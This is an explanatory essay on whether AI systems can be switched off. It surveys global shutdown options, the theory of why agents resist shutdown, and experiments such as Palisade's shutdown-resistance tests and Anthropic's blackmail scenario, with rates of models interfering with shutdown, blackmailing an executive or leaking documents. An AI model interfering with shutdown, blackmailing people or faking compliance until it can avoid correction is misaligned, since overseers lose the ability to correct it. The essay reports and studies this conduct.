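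A fix at the source may not reach the machines that already have the fault. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start normally, and staff had to repair machines by hand. Recovery therefore took days, even though CrowdStrike knew what had gone wrong and its customers wanted to help.

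Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites able to run a dangerous system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it. If someone has copied the weights, shutting down the developer's system does not stop the copy. If a system can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown, the shutdown is unlikely to work.

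### Stopping a system worldwide

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do if a catastrophically dangerous AI had spread around the world. Vermeer chose three options that might have global reach and that the country could perhaps carry out alone at short notice.

**Electromagnetic pulses.** The United States would detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground. Each explosion would produce a pulse that induces high voltages in wires and could destroy electronics. A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 detonations. Buildings would also protect much of the equipment inside them. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field's strength to a tenth, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded.

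The attack could wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to survive and to fight the AI. It would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Nobody can find out how well it would work without trying it. Vermeer concludes that the attack may not be a viable option, and that if officials can identify the target, they would do better to cut power to a data centre or a region.

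**Shutting down the internet.** This would stop the AI from spreading further or coordinating its copies, and Vermeer examines three ways of doing it.

- Networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest providers withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. The US government would need control of nearly all these companies at the same moment, and most are probably outside the country.
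- The domain name system translates the names of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all the root servers stopped, most lookups would probably fail after a day. But an AI could store the numerical addresses and do without the names.
- Workers could disconnect the exchange points where networks meet, along with undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private networks and satellites would still carry some. Vermeer thinks complete disconnection would be physically impossible in the time available.

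All three would disrupt banking, public safety, industry and the armed forces. They would also leave the AI running on the computers it already occupied, and people would have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

**Using other AI systems.** "Digital vermin" would be programs that copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would find and delete it. Both would do less damage to infrastructure than the other options, and a hunter running on whole data centres might have more computing power than an AI living on stolen machines. But nobody has built such tools, and they could also get out of control. Strict limits on a hunter might make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. Ideally the vermin would have an off switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

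Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, though highly speculative. He suggests that governments might combine several methods and should plan together before a crisis. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop such a system reliably, which makes prevention essential.

The study is preliminary and assumes a very capable opponent that can survive without human maintenance. It excludes local measures such as cutting power to data centres, so it provides no evidence that those would fail. It weakens the argument that governments could use force as a last resort. Vermeer also excluded strikes on power and computing infrastructure, such as the missile attacks Aschenbrenner had in mind, because a first look suggested they would be difficult to carry out globally.

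### Building a better switch

An ordinary off switch works only if an instruction gets through. Nitzberg suggests reversing this. Authorities would send every data-centre chip a message once a minute permitting it to run, and a chip that did not receive the message would stop. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a similar "operating license" for AI chips.

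This would make it much easier to reach every copy. Officials would not need to know which chips were running the dangerous system, since they could withhold permission from all of them. They could do so in about a minute, and an uncooperative data-centre owner could not simply ignore them. But someone would still have to notice the danger and decide to act.

Chips already in use without the mechanism would also keep working. The think tank says manufacturers would have to harden existing versions of the technology against tampering, and that countries with access to advanced chips would need to coordinate to ensure all such chips included it. A fault or cyberattack that stopped the signal could shut down every service that relied on it, so designers would have to protect against unintended shutdowns as well as failed ones.

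Governments may also object to a switch that another country controls. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that when the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026, other countries worried mainly about American control over a "kill switch". This worry strengthened the case for building their own AI. If they build it on chips without the mechanism, the switch will cover a smaller share of the world's computing power.

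The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, wants an international off switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional ability to restrict dangerous AI development and use worldwide. Governments would need to know where the advanced chips were and check how their owners used them. MIRI wants governments to build this ability and then use it to halt frontier development, without waiting for an emergency.

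Agreeing on the rules in advance would answer many of the questions about authority that Colgan and colleagues raise, and Vermeer also favours planning before a crisis. The proposal's weakness is that governments would have to agree on inspections and limits while competing with one another and still disagreeing about the danger. The existence of such a proposal also shows how far the world is from having the off switch that people often take for granted.

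*There May Be Powerful AI Safety Levers in the Energy Sector* suggests requiring physical shutdown mechanisms and regulating private power plants that would let a data centre bypass controls on the grid. These measures would address the backup-power problem at known sites, but not at small or hidden ones.

### The cost of stopping

People may object to losing an AI model that nobody has called dangerous, even when a newer one is available. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users complained. Some had built their work around it, while others missed its warmth and described losing a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

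OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after giving about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model on a given day. Some of them protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Users' attachment had helped delay the removal by six months but did not prevent it. *Can't we just unplug it?* predicts that emotional dependence will create perhaps as much pressure against switching systems off as economic dependence does. In a real emergency, OpenAI might win over many users by explaining the danger, but it would not have six months to remove the model.

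Economic dependence can be hard to see until a service fails. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, disrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, banks and many other services for much of the day. The fault began with an error in the address records for one database service in Virginia. Many of the people affected probably did not know that anything they used relied on that service. A government that ordered such a service shut down might not know in advance what else it was turning off.

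The outage also supports the more optimistic view, because society coped with losing a major service for a day. But engineers were trying to restore that service as quickly as they could. After a deliberate shutdown, they might have to keep it off until they were sure the danger had gone. Gruetzemacher warns that if they turned everything back on without removing the threat, they would face it again.

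He argues that officials would be more willing to authorise a shutdown if preparations for the damage were in place, including secure supplies of food and medicine and spare capacity in the power system. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) gives businesses similar advice, since a shutdown could disrupt their daily work. Such plans reduce the risk that people will leave a dangerous system running because they cannot manage without it.

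### Weaker systems in reserve

A company could also keep a weaker but better-understood model ready to take over. If a developer learned that copies of its newest model were cooperating in a cyberattack, it could immediately send its customers' requests to an older model, adjusting the instructions to suit it. Customers who used the newer model to defend their own networks could bring in human experts until the developer had fixed the problem. Regulators could require companies to set up and test such arrangements for important services.

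A company can more easily decide to switch off a dangerous AI system if it has a fallback, such as an older model, to take over the work. An older model works best as a fallback where it can do the job almost as well, as in customer service. It is less useful where the company adopted the newer model because nothing else could do the work. Some tasks may need ordinary software or trained people instead. Keeping those people's skills up to date costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so a company under pressure to cut costs has a reason to let them go.

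The older model may also share the fault, because developers often train successive models in similar ways. If the newer model had been running for months, it might also have had access to the systems that would switch customers to the older one. A developer would need to keep the older model and the controls for activating it out of the newer model's reach, and to test the older model for the same fault before relying on it.

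## Why a system might resist being turned off

Knight Capital's program did not resist being turned off, but a more capable system might. The usual argument is that the system would try to stay on, even without malice or a fear of death, because it could not finish its work if it were switched off.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any sufficiently advanced system would try to protect itself from harm, keep people from altering its goals, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies the "basic AI drives". The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the name "instrumental convergence" for the general thesis that many different final goals give a system the same intermediate aims, because those aims help with nearly any final goal. The best-known example comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who pointed out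 that a robot told to fetch the coffee can't do so "if it's dead".

The argument has four premises.

1. The system pursues a goal, meaning that it chooses actions by how much it expects them to advance that goal.
2. It would achieve less of the goal if someone turned it off.
3. It can foresee this.
4. It can do something to prevent it, at a cost smaller than the gain.

Suppose a robot sent to fetch coffee succeeds 99% of the time when nobody interferes, but there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its overall chance of success is about 94%. Disabling the switch first would raise that to 99%. But if tampering with the switch carried a 10% chance that the owner would scrap the robot, its chance of success after tampering would be only 89%, and a robot whose only goal was to fetch coffee would leave the switch alone. Guards, monitoring and penalties all work by making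 tampering less worthwhile, and they work less well on a system that can tamper without anyone noticing.

The second premise has exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and one that destroys itself so that a more capable AI with the same goals can take over.

### The 2019 debate

On 26 September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and that intelligence happened to help our primate ancestors compete for rank. Because AI systems have not evolved this way, they argued, their intelligence comes without a survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people set. They added that even among animals, the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Male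 elephants, for example, often fight for dominance, while females live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies.

None of the four premises mentions an instinct, so that is a good answer only to someone who expects a machine to fear death. Russell made the point about instinct in a Facebook thread about the article, which a LessWrong post reproduces as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby has a small chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing that button, even though Russell gave the robot no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

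LeCun said that he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world, where people could design a superintelligent machine and yet give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He compared this to building a car without brakes. He also made five specific points:

- Once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no further reason to stay on.
- Designers would include safeguards in the machine's objective.
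- They would keep a way of adding new safeguards when something unforeseen went wrong.
- The machine would still be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a person is to a virus.
- A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

The point about the coffee is correct and limits the argument, because the robot has a reason to resist only until its task is done. That is less reassuring for a system with a standing goal, such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, the example that opened the thread. LeCun's plan to add safeguards later assumes that the machine will let people add them. A system that pursues one objective has a reason to stop anyone from replacing that objective, since nothing would be pursuing it afterwards.

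Zador doubted that attacking people would be the robot's best plan, because people would retaliate. He compared Russell's solution to being asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and choosing 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly natural. An all-powerful robot could protect itself in other ways, he said, such as by putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is also something we are trying to avoid. Zador's objection is therefore stronger against stories in which machines kill people than against the claim that they would disable their off switches, and in both cases people could no longer rely on the switch.

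The two sides also disagreed about how often people set bad objectives. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell took this as proof that the company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun thought it unremarkable that a company had found a bad side effect and corrected it. The example supports both views, but Facebook's system could not resist the correction.

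Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell was not. If so, the remaining 0.1% is ten times the 0.01% often attributed to LeCun. Alexander Turner, an AI researcher, later complained in his *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that nobody in the thread had identified the right question. He wrote that they should have debated how probable it is, given what we believe about an AI's likely objective, that seeking power is its best policy, or that it learns to seek power.

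LeCun also said that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous, and that without a design for one they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, so this reason for setting the question aside no longer holds.

### The off-switch game

Russell's own remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. He was one of four researchers who worked out when such a machine would leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot considering an action whose value to a human is U. The robot wants whatever is good for the human, but it does not know U. It has three choices:

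- It can act at once without asking, which is worth E[U], the average value it expects.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational human who knows U allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if it is negative. Deferring to that human is therefore worth U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which mathematicians write as max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average cannot be less than either alternative:

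E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If the robot is uncertain whether its action would turn out well or badly, deferring to the human is strictly better. The robot leaves its off switch working because the human's decision gives it information about whether the action is good.

Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10, and the robot is 70% confident that it is good. Acting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Deferring to a human who always judges correctly has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the human blocks the action when it is bad.

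Real people make mistakes. Let the human make the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e

Suppose a robot's action is worth 10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and being switched off is worth 0. The robot can act, or it can defer to a human who misjudges the action with probability e. If the robot is 70% confident that the action is good, acting is worth 4 and deferring is worth 7 − 10e, so deferring is better only if the human errs less than 30% of the time. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10e, so the human must err less than 1% of the time. A robot that thinks the action is probably good therefore defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it becomes very confident, for good reasons or bad, it has no reason to let the human switch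 it off unless the human almost never errs.

Sometimes a system should not defer to a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. They also found that designers cannot solve the problem of resistance to shutdown by making a robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because this makes the robot less useful. The loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

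The calculation changes when the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit. If the robot is still 99% confident but the bad outcome is −500, acting is worth 4.9 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 14.9e, so the robot should defer even to a human who errs up to a third of the time. This supports relying on off switches in the cases that estimates of catastrophe concern, provided the robot also regards the catastrophe as bad.

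The game assumes that the robot's only aim is to do what is good for the human. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that a programmer's mistake in describing what the robot should value can remove its incentive to obey. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory of robots that learn what people want by observing them.) The game also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

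### Making a system indifferent to shutdown

Another approach leaves the system's goal alone and tries to make the system indifferent to being turned off. Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) introduces the idea with a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. An extremely intelligent AI could take control of the explosives or the person, unless something removed its reason to do so.

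Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried to work this out mathematically. Nate Soares is the reviewer who gave the highest estimate in Carlsmith's exercise, and Yudkowsky was a co-author. A corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or turn it off and does not interfere. They wanted a system with a shutdown button to meet five requirements:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
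2. It does not try to prevent anyone from pressing it.
3. It does not try to get the button pressed.
4. Any other systems it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it does its job.

Suppose a system values finishing its job at 10 and being shut down at 3. It then has a reason to stop people from pressing its off button. If it values being shut down at 20 instead, it has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. When the two values are equal, it has no reason to do either, but they are unlikely to stay equal. For example, a system that won the lottery might expect to achieve much more by staying on.

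Soares and colleagues therefore examined a version of Armstrong's method, which adjusts the payoff for shutdown automatically. For each action the system might take, a correction f is added to that payoff:

f = E[value of the job if nobody presses] − E[value of shutting down if somebody does]

The system then expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the button. When someone presses it, the system shuts down, and it will not sacrifice any of its work to make a press more or less likely. But the method fails in two other ways.

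One problem with the correction is that the system will make no effort to keep the shutdown mechanism working. A system writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site could, with slightly more work, make the machines halt safely when someone presses the button. But the correction makes up in advance for whatever goes wrong after a shutdown, so the system has no reason to do even that small amount of extra work.

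The other is that the system may arrange its own shutdown after bad luck. Suppose it values heads at 10 and tails at 0, so that watching a fair coin toss is worth 5. It could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin landed heads, so the average value in the unpressed cases would be 10. The correction makes the pressed cases worth the same, so the system values the whole plan at 10 and builds the arm. A system that could not reach its button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive after any bad luck, so that people would press the button.

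Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might solve the coin problem, but expected the machinery problem to be harder. They also noted that nobody had defined shutdown properly. A system halfway through putting up a building could endanger people by abandoning its machines at once, but taking the building down safely might keep the system running for days.

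These results concern idealised systems that perfectly maximise a value written down in advance, but developers do not build language models that way. The results are more relevant to LeCun's claim in 2019 that "simple terms in the objective" would easily prevent bad behaviour. Soares and colleagues tried some of the obvious terms, and each gave the system a new reason to misbehave. They compared penalties for deception to fitting a cooling element in a toaster that burns the bread, and expected them to fail too, because the system would look for ways of misleading people that the penalties did not cover.

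### What the power-seeking theorems show

Russell's coffee robot shows that one goal can lead a system to avoid shutdown. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues asked how common such goals are. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and always follows the best possible plan. They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well the agent can do starting from that state, averaged across many possible sets of rewards.

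If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in an "off" state receives 1/2 per step on average. A patient agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one can expect about 2/3 per step. The best available reward is higher, on average, when the agent has more states to choose from.

Turner and colleagues proved that, in many environments where someone can shut the agent down, most sets of rewards make it best for the agent to keep its options open. For example, suppose the agent can end up in any one of ten states, one of which is being off, and each state has a different reward. Of all the ways to assign those ten rewards to the states, only a tenth give being off the highest reward. In the rest, a patient agent with perfect foresight avoids being turned off.

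This disproves the claim that a system would avoid shutdown only if somebody had built in a survival instinct. It does not give the probability that a real system will avoid shutdown, because rewards in training are not random and trained systems do not follow perfect plans. Turner extended the theory to learned behaviour in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). But *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes his argument that trained systems do not generally try to maximise the reward used to train them.

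Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate in Carlsmith's exercise, objects to counting goals in this way. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents will go there and stay. Either adding Dreamland is an easy way to make AI safe, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is much like being off, in which case the number of states is weak evidence of what the agent will do. Similarly, most ways of shuffling a person's values would have them robbing old ladies instead of helping them across the road, but people do not acquire their values by shuffling.

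This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but a weaker one to Russell's argument, which does not depend on counting. Developers deliberately train agents to finish tasks, and an agent can finish most tasks only if it stays on.

In 2023, the AI researchers Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to take training into account. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training, and showed that in some unfamiliar situations most of those sets favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that this assumption would make learning useless outside the training examples. An agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes, for example, might still steal an albino snake because it had never seen one. Modern models generalise far better than that. But Thorstad's reply leaves open which lesson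 they will generalise, since a model may have learned both to obey people and to overcome anything that interrupts its work.

Thorstad also points out that agents can have several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people. His other example is his dog, which sometimes ignores what he wants but will not eat him. An urgent request to shut down is also a warning that something may be going badly wrong, so a system that cares about people should take it seriously.

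This reasoning works if the system cares about the harm, as in the off-switch game with a possible loss of 500. Thorstad is far more confident than Carlsmith that developers can build such systems, so they disagree about the off switch partly because they disagree about what training will produce.

### Systems that would accept shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, the problem Soares and colleagues found is general. An agent that prefers the outcome it expects if the shutdown button isn't pressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. Thornley's solution is an agent with no preference between running for longer and running for less time. It would prefer collecting two coins in five minutes to collecting one in five minutes, but would have no preference between any five-minute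 run and any two-minute run.

This differs from Armstrong's indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two £10 notes will choose whichever one you add a penny to, which is why the indifferent system needed constant correction. Someone who cannot decide between a career in law and one in music will probably still be undecided if the law firm offers another £10 a year. Philosophers call such preferences incomplete. Because a small change does not create a preference, nobody has to keep the two options exactly balanced.

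Thorstad describes a 2026 test of the idea by Carissa Cullen and colleagues. They trained agents to move around a small grid collecting coins, with a button that delayed shutdown. The training rewarded agents for varying the length of their runs at random and for collecting as many coins as possible in each. To measure the randomness they used

−Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each length. With two possible lengths, this reaches its maximum of 1 when each is equally likely. The agents came close to the best possible scores for both randomness and coin collecting.

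Thorstad objects that such agents incur a high "safety tax". In one example, pressing the button extends a run from two steps to five, and an ordinary agent presses it to collect both coins on the grid. Thornley's kind of agent presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the longer run offered a thousand coins. Some of this loss is intended, because the agent could get the extra coins only by delaying its own shutdown. But the agent still delays shutdown half the time when it gives up nothing by doing so. The design aims to remove the agent's willingness to give something up in order to stay on, but it does not guarantee that the agent will never interfere with the off switch.

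Other researchers propose making the system want to shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an early version of this idea from 2016, in which every state except shutdown has a negative reward. That agent turns itself off as soon as it can, which is fairly safe but not very useful. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose using this desire as a tripwire, so that an AI that gains dangerous abilities uses them to turn itself off.

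*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes a design with two sandboxes, one inside the other. The AI's main goal is to shut down, and its second goal is to be useful. An off button lies just outside the inner sandbox, which is deliberately weak enough that any AI with a worrying ability could get out. If developers were worried about unrestricted internet access, for example, they could set up a web page that turned the AI off when it visited, and tell the AI the address. An AI too weak to reach the button would do its job instead, while a dangerously capable one would turn itself off.

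The safety valve could work even if nobody had noticed the danger, which is the common cause that defeats most other safeguards. Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers who used it would never create a dangerous AI, but the proof needs four assumptions:

- Every dangerous ability comes after a weaker one that is enough to open the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system with that weaker ability before trying anything more powerful.
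- The system immediately presses the button.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. The second is a version of the gradual progress that LeCun expects. The third could fail for a language model trained to complete every task, because it might finish its other work before turning itself off. The fourth requires a company whose product has just stopped working to hold back when it could strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Conitzer also worries that people might come to depend on a powerful AI that then worked out how to shut itself down.

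### Which systems the argument covers

The argument does not cover software like Knight Capital's, which could not foresee a shutdown. It barely covers a chatbot that answers one question and stops, since running longer would gain it almost nothing. It applies much more to an agent that works towards a goal for weeks, can read messages about plans to replace it, and has access to the computers it runs on. Companies have a commercial reason to build such agents, because customers will pay more for one that gets around obstacles than for one that gives up. Companies can still weaken the fourth premise by denying an agent access to its own controls.

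Today's models are harder to classify because nobody writes their goals down as a formula, and a model may pursue a task persistently in one setting and drop it in another. The theory gives a reason to test such models for shutdown resistance, but it cannot predict how often they will resist.

Soares and colleagues raise a further problem for those tests. A system that knows its programmers want it to have different goals may behave as they wish until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. Safety tests and the off switch could both fail against such a system. A model that lets people turn it off may have no reason to resist, or it may expect resistance to fail. Tests are therefore more informative about models that cannot plan that far ahead than about the more capable models that would be hardest to stop.

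## Experiments on whether models resist shutdown

Palisade Research, an American non-profit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known tests of whether language models let people turn them off. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes how Palisade gave each model simple maths problems to solve on a computer, which the model operated by typing commands. Partway through, the model received a notice that the computer would shut down, which would leave the problems unfinished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs.

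Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time, but three of OpenAI's models still interfered in some runs. Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 never interfered, with or without the instruction.

Some readers objected that Palisade had given the models two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept being turned off. Palisade tried four clearer wordings, the strongest of which put the shutdown ahead of every other instruction. Interference became less common but did not stop. One OpenAI model, codex-mini, interfered in 47% of runs after Palisade told it to allow the shutdown even if it had not finished. Moving the shutdown instruction to the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, made the models interfere more often, even though OpenAI trains its models to give those instructions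 priority over a user's. Palisade could not explain this result.

Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, covered thirteen models. Thorstad reports that the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) interfered with shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instructions about it. When the user's message asked them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still interfered in 67% of runs when Palisade added that it should comply even at the expense of its task, but in only 2% when Palisade told it to put shutdown above everything else.

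Thorstad thinks these results provide little evidence about catastrophe. Nobody would have been harmed in the test, it covered a single task, and one model out of thirteen accounted for most of the resistance once the instructions were clear. He would count the other twelve largely as evidence against widespread resistance. I think that is fair for the runs with an instruction. But by an off switch most people mean a plain request to shut down, and these models needed to be told in advance that the request would take priority over their work.

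### Were the instructions unclear?

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who work on understanding the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, built a similar test and read what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote while deciding what to do. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. They ran each version 1,000 times:

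- With no advance warning about shutdown, Gemini complied at once in 7% of runs.
- When they warned it that a shutdown might come and that it must comply, it did so in 84%.
- When they also made clear that the shutdown took precedence, and what complying would involve, it did so in 100%.
- It still complied in 100% when they added that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped.

The 7% looks worse than it is because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, whereas Palisade counted only successful interference. The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, with no resistance in 500 runs of each version. All three models always complied when the shutdown request came after they had finished the problems.

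Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive. They called it evidence of a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends any harm. They did not claim that their wording of the instructions would work elsewhere.

Palisade largely agrees about the cause. Its researchers say they never claimed an overall survival motive, and that a drive to complete tasks explains much of what they saw. But they disagree about how much the successful wording proves. They argue that a researcher who searches long enough can find instructions that remove almost any behaviour, and that finding them does not explain why the behaviour occurred. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer wordings in its own test, they worked less well than Google DeepMind's.

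A small replication supports both Palisade and DeepMind. *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week BlueDot Impact project, ran Palisade's test 100 times on o4-mini with an instruction to allow shutdown. The model interfered in about 15% of runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. With DeepMind's wording, it interfered in none of another 100 runs.

Even 1,000 runs without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of producing such a record. Testing for a rate of 0.01% with the same confidence would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, and those runs would have to resemble the emergency in which somebody needed to switch the model off.

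DeepMind's explanation is close to the theory of self-preservation, in which Russell's coffee robot also resists shutdown only because its task is unfinished. One reader of the DeepMind post made much the same point, arguing that the models had seen that staying on would help them and had merely given more weight to an explicit order. A co-author of the post replied that the behavior concerned one task and one interruption, and was no evidence that training had given the models a general habit of protecting themselves. Even such narrow resistance is enough to defeat an off switch if the task is long and nobody has written the right instructions, though it is much easier to fix than a general habit would be.

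### Blackmail in an invented company

In Palisade's test, shutdown only stopped models from finishing a set of maths problems. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, also from 2025, examined what models do when told that their employer is about to replace them. Sixteen models from several developers each played an email agent at an invented company. From the emails, the model could learn that an executive planned to wipe it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Anthropic recorded how often each model blackmailed him.

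In one version, Anthropic had told the model to serve American interests, and the company was replacing it with a model that had the opposite aim. In another, the model had no assigned goal, and its replacement would have the same priorities but perform better. The table gives the blackmail rates for eight of the models, based on 100 runs of each version.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
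|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved as though they cared about the goal Anthropic had given them, and almost never blackmailed anyone without it. The goal cannot explain Claude Opus 4's 86% blackmail rate. No model blackmailed anyone when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals.

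Models also behaved harmfully without a threat of replacement. In a third version, Anthropic guaranteed that the model would stay in service but had the company abandon the model's goal. All 16 models leaked confidential documents to a supposed competitor at least some of the time.

Critics call these scenarios contrived, and Anthropic admits it. It repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of its own models misbehave more, and wrote emails suggesting that honest persuasion had already failed and that nobody else could intervene in time. The 96% rate is therefore a poor guide to how often Claude Opus 4 would blackmail a real employer. The same model never interfered in Palisade's first tests, so neither result describes a fixed trait. But the prompts also led models they weren't designed for to misbehave, so the behaviour is less likely to be a quirk of one company's training.

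A direct order helped less than it had with the maths problems. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% when Anthropic told it not to use people's personal affairs as leverage.

Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. Over 500 runs, the model blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it said the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it said it was being tested. Tests may therefore understate the danger, because models behave better when they recognise one. However, what a model writes about its beliefs may not match what causes its behaviour, and Anthropic did not treat the result as conclusive.

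Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use at the time. In remarks that thezvi quotes in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the research team attributed this to limits on agents, which in 2025 often could not send an email without a person's approval. Companies have since relaxed many such limits.

### Newer models

Later work suggests that developers can train much of this behaviour away. *From 8B to Frontier* extended the blackmail test and two related ones to 22 models from nine developers, under five sets of instructions that ranged from safety warnings to open permission. It found that OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to have largely fixed the problem in GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. According to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, also describe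 substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team found that earlier reports of models scheming to stay on depended largely on prompts that stressed how important the goal was. The behaviour fell to almost nothing when the team removed that language, and businesses rarely write such prompts (Kahn 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). This is reassuring for ordinary use, but less so for a model whose training has already taught it that its goal is important.

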